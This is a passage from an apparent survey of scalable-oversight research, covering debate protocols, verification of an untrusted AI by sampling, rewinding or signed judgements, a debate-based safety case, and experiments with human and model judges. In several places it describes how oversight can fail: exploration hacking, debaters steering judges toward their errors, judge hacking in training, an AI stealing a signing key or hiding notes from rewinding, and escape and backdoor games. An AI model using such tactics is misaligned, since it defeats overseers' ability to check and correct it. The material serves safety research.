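Bob's part is now a small calculation followed by a random choice. When there are few subclaims, an overseer could do this on a laptop and would no longer need to assume that an opponent is honest. This makes the protocol much more like questioning a single prover. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition in Chen and colleagues' single-prover work is a special case of their own.

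### Why sensitive arguments stay expensive

Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better without knowing more about how the human judge decides. If every step of an argument has fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different, then any checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. This matches the number of questions their protocol asks, apart from the repetitions needed for higher confidence.

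As with clause 137, a checker that asks too few questions will probably miss some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole tree of subclaims and Bob is honest.

The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly efficient debate, in which the lawyer reads only one clause of the contract. Bob has to assess all 200 clauses to find the bad one, by predicting what the lawyer would think of each. An able and honest opponent can take over nearly all the lawyer's work, but the total work shrinks only if the argument can tolerate errors.

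Many useful arguments may fail that test. UK AISI expects most practical computations to include at least one unstable step. For example, if the AI misunderstands the question, the answer will be wrong even if many papers support it.

### How little the judge has to read

The judge's share of the work can be tiny. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, counts how many bits of the question and the debate the judge must read. For a question n bits long, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed hint for each length of question.)

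Suppose a circuit with about a million gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The debate is about a million bits long, but the judge reads only about 23 of them: 20 for the gate's number, one for its value and two for its inputs.

If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, no protocol can let the judge read far fewer than log₂ n bits. A judge that reads k bits, choosing where to look next based on what it has read, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places. If 2ᵏ is less than n, there is some bit of the question that the judge can never read, and that bit may decide the answer. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

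The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and most of the bits only specify where the judge should look, so these numbers don't mean that 23 human opinions could settle any question. The paper leaves open how many bits the judge needs when the debaters have limited computing power or the computation depends on human values.

### From a theorem to a deployed system

A customer who verifies a quantum computer can run the protocol on every answer, so it doesn't matter how the company built the machine. Debate, by contrast, is mainly a way to train AI. People judge some debates during training, and afterwards the system answers questions without a human judge. Even if the theorem is correct, a developer still has to show that the training worked and that its effects last.

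Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what this would take. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims:

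1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small after deployment.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm if it makes mistakes that rarely.

Theorems about debate support the second claim, provided that the human answers are good enough. They do not establish the other three.

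The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking. A model might avoid using a strong counterargument in training so that training never reinforces it. If both debaters do this, their results may stabilize and look like an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob to attack. If Alice's rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence that neither debater was holding much back. They also expect to need new methods that examine the model's internals.

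The third claim is necessary because the questions people ask after deployment may differ from those in training. The developer would keep running debates on new questions and retraining the system on the results. It then matters a great deal how much damage the system could do before the next retraining.

That leads to the fourth claim. An error rate of 1% allows 100 wrong answers in 10,000, and the system might save them for when they would do the most harm. The sketch therefore describes a setting where a few bad answers can't do much damage. One copy of the AI discusses research with staff but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks, and send back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

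The October 2026 protocol could help with the second and fourth claims, because its guarantee covers each question separately. But that would require running the debate on the deployed system's actual answers, with enough repetitions and human judgements to catch a lie. Training on a sample of debates would not be enough.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. *Computational Complexity Theory* calls the debate protocols released up to 2025 insufficient in some way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally, arguing that they tend to justify a finished system, whereas older safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it starts from a specific hazard and its last two claims concern deployment.

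The sketch also excludes questions that require value judgements and assumes that the AI is not extremely superhuman. It therefore does not cover an AI that drafts contracts, because that work requires value judgements. An agent with internet access would need a different argument for the fourth claim.

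## One untrusted AI, judged tasks and no opponent

Debate needs one of the two AI systems to argue for the truth, and Chen and colleagues add that it assumes the two are evenly matched. An overseer with only one AI, and no particular reason to trust a copy of it, would prefer something closer to Mahadev's protocol, which does not depend on a second, honest machine.

Barbara and colleagues' theorem rules this out for arbitrary computations that consult a judge, so each of three proposals from 2026 adds an assumption. Chen and colleagues assume that the result still holds even if a few judgements are wrong. A second team keeps that assumption and lets the overseer return the AI to an earlier state, which reduces the work of checking and removes the need for cryptography. The third proposal has the judge sign every answer.

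### Checking a sample of the judgements

Suppose a law firm has 100,000 clauses from old contracts. A program asks a lawyer whether each clause favours the client, trains a small classifier on the answers, and uses it to assess a new clause. No lawyer has time for 100,000 questions, so an AI predicts the answers, runs the program and reports that the new clause is favourable. Suppose also that changing any 1,000 of the correct answers would not change the program's output. Then, if the AI's report is false, more than 1% of the answers it used must be wrong.

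The overseer can pick 300 of the questions at random and ask the lawyer to answer them. If more than 1% of the AI's answers are wrong, the chance that all 300 match the lawyer's is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Checking about 1,375 questions would reduce that chance to one in a million. These numbers would be the same for 100 million clauses.

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output doesn't change when someone alters at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers. The number of questions the judge must answer then grows in proportion to 1/ε. They consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right would not mean much.

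The sample covers only the answers, so the AI must also prove that the program gives the reported output when it uses them. No lawyer takes part in that calculation, so older methods for checking computations apply. Chen and colleagues use one in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and almost always rejects if the list is far from every list that would produce the claimed output.

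### Why the AI has to commit first

In the law firm's program, all the questions come from the files. Many other programs choose later questions based on earlier answers, which gives a dishonest AI more opportunity to deceive.

Suppose the overseer asks for entry 5,000 in the record of questions and answers. The AI can reply with a question that the program would never have reached, together with the answer the lawyer would give. The overseer asks the lawyer, who confirms the answer. To find out whether the question belongs at entry 5,000, the overseer would need the earlier answers that led to it. But the AI can invent different earlier answers for each entry the overseer inspects. Every sampled judgement would be genuine, even though no single run of the program would contain them all.

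Chen and colleagues therefore make the AI commit to the whole record before it learns which entries the overseer will inspect. In one version, the AI sends checksums, which are summaries calculated from the record. Two different records that are both close to the correct one never have the same checksum, so the AI can't switch between them, however much computing power it has. But with a million questions and ε at 1%, the checksums must distinguish records that differ in up to 20,000 places, so they can't be very short. The number of questions for the judge also grows with the number of levels, which is how many times the program waits for answers before choosing more questions.

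The other version uses a hash tree. The AI combines the entries in pairs with a hash function, then combines the results the same way until a single short value remains. It sends this value, and can later reveal any entry with a short proof that the entry was there from the start. The overseer asks the judge 2/ε questions, however many levels there are. This version is sound only if the AI can't find two inputs with the same hash, so it depends on a hardness assumption.

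### An honest AI that predicts badly

Both versions reject if a single sampled answer differs from the judge's. This rule never rejects the honest prover in the formal model, but a real AI has to predict most of the answers. If it predicts the lawyer correctly 98% of the time, it will pass all 300 checks only about 0.2% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it can get at most one answer in 2,850 wrong.

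An overseer could allow some mismatches if the task were more robust, so that the output could be false only if more than 10% of the answers were wrong. In a sample of 300, an honest AI with 98% accuracy would average 6 mismatches, and a dishonest one that made the output false would average more than 30. An overseer who rejected the output at 16 or more mismatches would almost always tell the two apart. This doesn't work if the threshold is 1%, because an honest AI's 2% of errors could be enough to make its output false.

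### A judge that is a polynomial

Another protocol by Chen and colleagues needs no robustness and only one question to the judge. It assumes that a low-degree polynomial gives the judge's answers.

For example, suppose the oracle squares numbers, and a program queries it on 2 and then 5. The AI commits to a polynomial G that lists the questions and a polynomial F that lists the answers. G(t) is 3t − 1, so G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5, and F(t) is (3t − 1)². The AI proves that the program gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The overseer then picks a random t, say 7. The AI reveals that G(7) = 20 and F(7) = 400, and the overseer asks the oracle to square 20.

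If the AI had changed even one answer, its F would differ from the correct polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points, so checking at a t chosen from trillions of possibilities would almost certainly reveal the change.

The program never asked about 20, but the protocol needs an oracle that can answer questions outside its normal range, and a lawyer can't answer them. A standard formula extends a database to such points, but each new value may depend on every entry, so the overseer has to trust whoever calculates it.

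### Restoring the AI to a saved state

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi, replaces the cryptographic commitment with rewinding, which is possible because the AI is software. Once the AI has fixed its record, the overseer saves its state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The AI has no memory of the earlier question, so that question can't affect its answer. For the overseer, this is as good as a record written down in advance.

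In the ten-clause game, the overseer can ask one AI for the values in a clause, restore the AI to its state before the question, and then ask for the value of one variable. A false claim has the same 1/30 chance of being exposed as it does with two isolated provers. Any protocol for provers that can't communicate also works, with the same soundness, for one prover that the verifier can rewind.

Converting in the other direction, from rewinding to two provers, weakens the protocol. Suppose a rewinding protocol asks 100 questions and catches false claims two thirds of the time. Without rewinding, the verifier can ask one prover all 100 questions and repeat a random one to a second prover. The guaranteed chance of catching a false claim then drops to about 1 in 150 per run.

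The AI's record contains the judge's answers and every step of the calculation. The AI encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which turns a small difference between two records into a difference in many places. The overseer reads a few symbols to check the calculation, then samples some of the recorded answers and asks the judge the questions they belong to.

For an ε-robust computation, the theorem guarantees the following:

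- The overseer always accepts a correct output from an honest AI, and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/3, however powerful the AI is. Restoring the AI to its starting state and repeating the protocol k times lowers this to 3⁻ᵏ.
- Each run puts about 1.8/ε questions to the judge, regardless of the number of levels.
- The AI's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The overseer reads the program once in advance. After that, its work depends almost entirely on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output.

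### Seventy-six questions instead of 67 million

The team tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image as input and classifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The task was to run the judge on many random selections of six pixels from one image and report whether it output a given digit more than half the time.

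The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million. At every size, the overseer needed a median of 74 to 80 questions, typically 76, to keep the chance of accepting a false result below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. At the largest size, the task required 840,000 times as many questions. The overseer took less computing time than doing the task directly from about seven million views, and an eighth as much at 67 million. The prover took about 60 times as long as doing the task directly. The experiment only looked up stored answers, so that ratio would shrink if each judgement meant running a model.

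The number of random checks needed depends on the task's robustness, which is the fraction of votes that must change to change the result. For a typical image, that fraction was about 31%, and 77 checks bring the chance of missing every wrong vote below 2⁻⁴¹. A task with 1% robustness would need about 2,800 checks for the same confidence.

The team had selected 50 images for which the result was correct and at least 12.5% robust, and it assumed that saving and restoring the prover used no resources. The team also points out that for a simple majority vote, the overseer could poll about as many random views and ignore the prover. The protocol is needed when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the program in this experiment did neither. The experiment is good evidence that the protocol runs with the expected resources, but weak evidence that it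 helps with oversight.

A second experiment involved no judge. It used Flock, a fast system for proving that someone calculated a batch of hashes correctly. Replacing Flock's cryptographic commitments with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because it no longer had to hash the record and partly because it could use less demanding security settings. With an ordinary non-interactive proof, a cheater can retry in private until it gets random challenges that suit it, so Flock's default settings aim to make this take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A prover under the overseer's control gets one attempt per run, and the overseer sees it.

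### Memory that the overseer does not restore

Rewinding gives no protection if the AI can leave itself a note outside the saved state, so the overseer has to close the same channels it would close to stop two copies of a model from communicating.

The formal definition is even stricter, because the AI's reply may depend only on the claim and the messages up to the point the overseer has restored. If a model chooses its words at random, the overseer must therefore also save and restore its source of randomness. Access to a clock or a live website would also break the condition.

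Also, only whoever controls the machine can rewind the model. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't rewind it, and a regulator who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the developer did. Both the customer and the regulator would still need cryptographic commitments or signatures.

### Why a quantum verifier can't do the same

Nobody can save a quantum computer's state in this way, because copying an unknown quantum state is impossible and measuring one usually disturbs it. Restarting the computer doesn't bring it back to the same point either. In Mahadev's protocol, the device measures a random output y before the verifier chooses between a test and a measurement. A new run would almost certainly produce a different y, so the verifier can't request both the test and the measurement for the same y.

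Sometimes even a restart is impossible. QMA is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate, possibly a quantum state, that a quantum computer can check. The prover may have only one copy of the certificate and no way to make another. The owner of a quantum banknote has the same problem when proving that it is genuine. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) explains that earlier protocols with a classical verifier needed many copies of the certificate and destroyed them all.

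Their own protocol uses one copy and usually restores it. As in Mahadev's protocol, the verifier sends functions with a trapdoor, and the prover applies them and measures the output. There are two kinds of function, which the prover can't tell apart. With one kind, the measurement permanently reduces the prover's superposition to a single value. With the other, the verifier can use the trapdoor afterwards to help the prover recover the superposition.

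The only lasting disturbance then comes from the verifier's decision to accept or reject. If the certificate was almost certain to pass, learning that it passed hardly changes the certificate. The verifier can then test the same copy again, which matters because a single test may have only a small chance of catching a false claim.

The guarantee requires a stronger form of the LWE assumption and an honest verifier. It is also weaker for poor certificates. If a quantum verifier would accept a certificate two thirds of the time, the classical verifier is only guaranteed to accept it about one third of the time, and the check may destroy the certificate. Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to protect the prover from a verifier that tries to destroy the certificate, but they leave the details to future work.

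Even with this protocol, the verifier can't keep a spare copy of the prover or question it twice from the same point. An overseer who controls an AI's machine can do both by copying files. This advantage doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about hard problems.

### Signed opinions

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the judge digitally sign each answer with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The AI collects the signed answers and runs the program. It then gives a succinct argument that it has a record in which the program reaches the claimed output and every signature is valid. Checking such a record is an ordinary computation, because checking a signature doesn't involve the judge. The overseer therefore needs only the public key from the judge.

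The protocol works for every computation, including ones with no robustness, if the signatures and the hash function are secure. If the lawyer rejects one clause out of 200, the AI has no signed approval for that clause and can't forge one.

But the lawyer still has to read every clause, because a prediction of the lawyer's opinion doesn't carry the lawyer's signature. Signing therefore saves time for the overseer but not for the judge. It is most useful when many people rely on the same judgements or when the same question keeps coming up. A lawyer could sign an opinion on a standard clause once, and the AI could use it for thousands of contracts. Signing is also practical when answers take little work to produce, for example when secure hardware runs a database or a model and signs its outputs.

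Everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. An AI that stole the key could forge a signature on any opinion. Even a genuine signature doesn't guarantee that the opinion is correct.

Chiesa and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for privacy. Suppose an AI uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights, and a physician answers the medical questions. The employer can check that the physician's signed answers support the conclusion without seeing the records, the questions or the answers. The physician still learns whatever the questions reveal.

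They also prove that a single prover can't offer this kind of privacy for every computation if the judge's answers are unsigned. The argument is similar to the one about clause 137. Suppose an AI claims to know a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A cheating AI could choose a molecule at random and act as if it had passed. To catch this, the verifier must have that molecule tested, so it has to know which molecule it is. Any protocol that catches the cheat must therefore also reveal an honest prover's molecule. The formal proof assumes that the test results are random and independent. It applies even if the verifier does more work than the computation requires, and it extends to debate.

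### Contracts in which one clause decides everything

Sampling can't replace a lawyer who reads the whole contract, because it will probably miss a single bad clause such as clause 137.

Yet two papers open with tasks that are not robust as described. Chen and colleagues' paper opens with a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* opens with an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken, where a single memo could decide the answer.

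Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote protects against careless lawyers, but it doesn't make the contract robust. If five lawyers judge each of the 200 clauses, there are 1,000 answers. If all five would reject clause 137, the AI has to falsify only three answers to change the majority. That is 0.3% of the total, compared with 0.5% when there was one lawyer. Adding more lawyers lowers the share towards 0.25%.

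The overseer could settle for a weaker claim, such as "at least 95% of the clauses are acceptable". If that claim is false, checking 59 random clauses gives about a 95% chance of finding an unacceptable one. This may be good enough for training, where fixing any bad clause improves the AI's chances of passing, but not for a client about to sign a contract that might contain one ruinous clause.

Tasks that pool many judgements, such as surveys, average ratings and classifiers trained on large sets of labels, are better candidates. But for surveys and averages, the overseer can often take a sample without the AI's help. The protocols are most useful when the program does a long calculation with the judgements and no small group of them decides the result. Chen and colleagues list finding realistic tasks of this kind as an open problem.

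Someone also has to know how robust the task is. The MNIST team could calculate this exactly because it had all the votes. An overseer who can't collect all the judgements usually can't calculate it. Li and colleagues' debate protocol handles this better because it measures sensitivity from the debater's answers.

All these protocols also require a written program for the task. A program can check a finished contract by querying the lawyer about each clause, but nobody can write a list of questions that would establish it is the contract the client needed. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check such work.

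## Judges who make mistakes

A laptop running Freivalds' check multiplies matrices the same way whoever supplied them. Flattery and persistence have no effect on it, and if it makes an error, a second run is very unlikely to repeat it.

Repetition removes only some human errors. If each lawyer independently has a 40% chance of misjudging a clause, the majority of 101 lawyers will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if 60% of all lawyers misjudge the clause because they rely on the same outdated rule, the majority of 101 randomly chosen lawyers will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more lawyers raises that error rate.

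### When the judge's mistake defines the right answer

In theorems that treat human judgement as an oracle, the right answer is whatever the judge would say. Suppose clause 137 is illegal, but the lawyer doesn't know this and would accept it along with the other 199. The claim "the lawyer would accept all 200 clauses" is then true, so completeness guarantees that an honest prover can get the contract approved. Asking the lawyer about more clauses won't reveal the mistake, and neither will an honest opponent who can only dispute predictions of the lawyer's answers, because those predictions are accurate.

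The opponent might do better by showing the lawyer the statute. In the oracle model, "Is clause 137 acceptable, given this statute?" is a different question, and the task's designer has to allow it to be asked.

A quantum computer's customer can make a similar mistake by submitting the wrong circuit, and the protocol will then certify that circuit's output. Other people can find the mistake by reading the circuit gate by gate, but nobody has a list of a lawyer's misconceptions.

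In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving (2025) explains that theorems about debate assume there is a computation that would give a safe answer if someone ran it in full with real human answers. If people are systematically wrong about some questions, the computation has to reach its conclusion through other questions, which Irving considers a demanding requirement.

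### Steering towards the judge's weak points

Robustness helps when nobody can choose questions that exploit the judge's errors. The law firm's program tolerates 1,000 wrong answers out of 100,000, so its output is still right even if the lawyer would misjudge 500 clauses, all in the same direction. But those errors use up half the margin, so an AI could cause a false output by disagreeing with the lawyer on just over 500 clauses. The overseer therefore has to check 600 clauses instead of 300 to get the same protection.

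A debater has more control over what the judge is asked. Suppose people misjudge one question in 1,000, and Alice can split up her argument in 10,000 ways, each ending with a different question for the judge. People would misjudge about ten of those questions, and Alice needs only one. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob picks a subclaim at random, but from a list that Alice writes.

Training also searches for a judge's weak points. In one training run reported in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a model judge accepted more than 99.9% of the wrong answers that the trained model completed between steps 101 and 150. It also accepted 97% of the wrong answers that ran out of space before finishing.

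### Irving's proposal

Irving weakens the assumption that people are right. They may be wrong about a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and nobody has to know which ones.

The protocol also lets Bob choose a rule before the debate that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. If a marked question reaches the judge, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

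An honest Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so Alice gains nothing by steering towards them. But a dishonest Bob can mark questions that people get right, so Alice needs an argument that still holds whichever fraction ε of the answers is lost. Irving writes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

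Suppose a claim needs support from at least 50 of 99 papers, and Alice correctly says that 66 support it. If μ covers only the 99 questions about these papers and ε is 10%, Bob can overturn nine answers. That leaves 57, so Alice wins. If μ instead covers a million questions equally, Bob can overturn 100,000 answers, including all 99 about these papers, and Alice loses.

Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Irving's post, using the example of whether a particular program ever halts. Bob could overturn every answer relevant to that program while marking only a tiny share of the questions about all programs. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answer to compare with people's answers.

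Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. Sometimes a team of experts with plenty of time can give more accurate answers, and developers can compare these with ordinary answers to get a rough estimate of ε. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for their work, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds how much human error the protocol can guard against while remaining useful, but people may make more errors than that.

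If μ describes the questions people normally face, trained debaters might send the judge strange questions that all fall within the small fraction people get wrong. Developers can instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters produce, since they can observe those, but they then have to assume that people are mostly right about questions chosen by systems trained to win.

In practice, Bob can't write his rule down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving would borrow from cross-examination and save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate, then ask Cliff whether to reject each question that comes up. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff has to decide about each question before seeing the argument that leads to it, which could be very hard, and Irving isn't sure how to fix this.

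Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and a manipulator can push those mistakes in a chosen direction. Irving's assumption allows errors in any direction, but an ε measured when nobody is trying to persuade people could be much too low.

### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Judges did better with debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models also helped, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

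*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see all the evidence. Some of the early gains probably came from debaters quoting a story the judge could not see. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

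Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 human judges whose initial opinions were false about half the time. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably misjudge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

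The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, that group had only 92 judges, too few to show that their 57.6% accuracy was better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The debaters in that study had not been specially trained to win. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. The researchers had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, heavier in jargon, fallacious or anchored to an early impression. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points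 towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The stories may partly explain this difference, since the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

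The danger may be smaller or larger than these tricks suggest. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one model judge, and they told the debaters which tricks to use. A debater trained to win might never discover these tricks, or might find better ones.

People can also fail without any opponent misleading them. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers each judged 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer without checking.

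Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Many treated their failure to find a contradiction as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right.

A smaller experiment by the same team included a short debate. An older model, GPT-3.5, was right 75% of the time on its own. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The team also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model. They may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That would improve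 the score without helping anyone detect the model's errors.

### Experiments with model judges

Developers may want models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that change could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models started with much higher scores than people, probably because they already knew many of the facts, so most had less to gain.

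Panels of models had the same problem as lawyers who all rely on an outdated rule. The team gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief and others a false one, then let them deliberate. In panels of three, a copy that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When the team mixed different models, those in the minority changed their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

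Model judges also tend to accept answers they should reject. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the three best small judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that handle images as well as text. On average, the models rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation was attached, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them more often. Explanations written to persuade had no greater effect than ordinary ones.

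An independent critic can counteract this. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles. A critic then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and had no effect in the other two. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking it.

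These judges got nearly all the benefit from a single critique. Later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, although the theorem about ideal debaters depends on them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could check.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that honest debaters may have a natural advantage. This advantage favours the truth if the model's beliefs are true, but it favours the error if both copies of a model share a false belief.

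The evidence is less clear when debate is used to train models. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker judge, which improved the debaters' mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with debate exploited the reward less than models given standard training with AI feedback.

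Most of these experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can reject a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to the flaw. It provides worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on their errors, so researchers can test whether a judge found the real problem.

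### When the gap in ability grows

Quantum verification works however large the gap between laptop and quantum computer, provided that the protocol's assumptions hold. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how AI overseers perform as the gap between them and the models they oversee widens. They had models of different strengths play four games and gave each model separate Elo ratings, like those in chess, for overseeing and for resisting oversight. They compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent should score about 1 point in 11 games.

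The team used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed with a general gap of 400 points. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 90% chance each have an 81% chance of both succeeding.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
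|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge's estimated accuracy in debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though debate looks far better than the other games.

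The curves for debate are more encouraging. On the main set of questions, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. In the backdoor game, stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers, mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were better hidden.

These estimates depend on straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, which were instructed to deceive but not trained to do so. Engels and colleagues also assume that debaters really oppose each other. The estimates are therefore a poor forecast for any particular system, but they show that success depends heavily on the game.

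### Is good work easier to recognise than to produce?

Scalable oversight depends on people being able to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues that they usually can. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if someone names the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail, a programmer can confirm the bug fairly easily. People can also tell who is winning a match without being good enough to play in it, or choose a phone without knowing how to build one.

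Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than deciphering someone else's, and he doubts that anyone has a good way to recognise good economic policy. But he believes that research, including research on AI alignment, is easier to evaluate than to produce. If so, people could delegate much of it to AI and use other AI systems to point out the flaws.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes a similar view to Paul Christiano and rejects it. Wentworth expects that careful research would reveal serious faults in most of the products around his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults. He expects AI systems to produce alignment research with the same sort of hidden faults.

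His other examples concern work that people need to trust. A contractor delivers a large program, and the client wants to know that it does the right thing and has no security holes. Writing down exactly what "the right thing" means may take as much work as writing the program. In another, 100 workers each make one part of a product, and the product fails. Even after the failure, nobody can easily tell whether a particular worker did a good job.

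One commenter replied that buyers have limited time and don't need the best possible refrigerator. People benefit greatly from relying on others' work, even when a thorough investigation would find room for improvement. This argument is a good defence of ordinary shopping, but it is weaker when one hidden fault could be disastrous, such as a ruinous clause in a contract.

Leike and Wentworth both mention NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, but the concept doesn't settle their disagreement. As another commenter pointed out, choosing the best refrigerator for someone's long-term values isn't a problem in the mathematical sense, because nobody can describe even a very slow computation that would solve it. For a quantum circuit, such a computation exists, and theorems establish how much work a verifier needs to check the result under stated assumptions. For AI tasks without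 a specification, people have to find out by experiment how much work checking takes.

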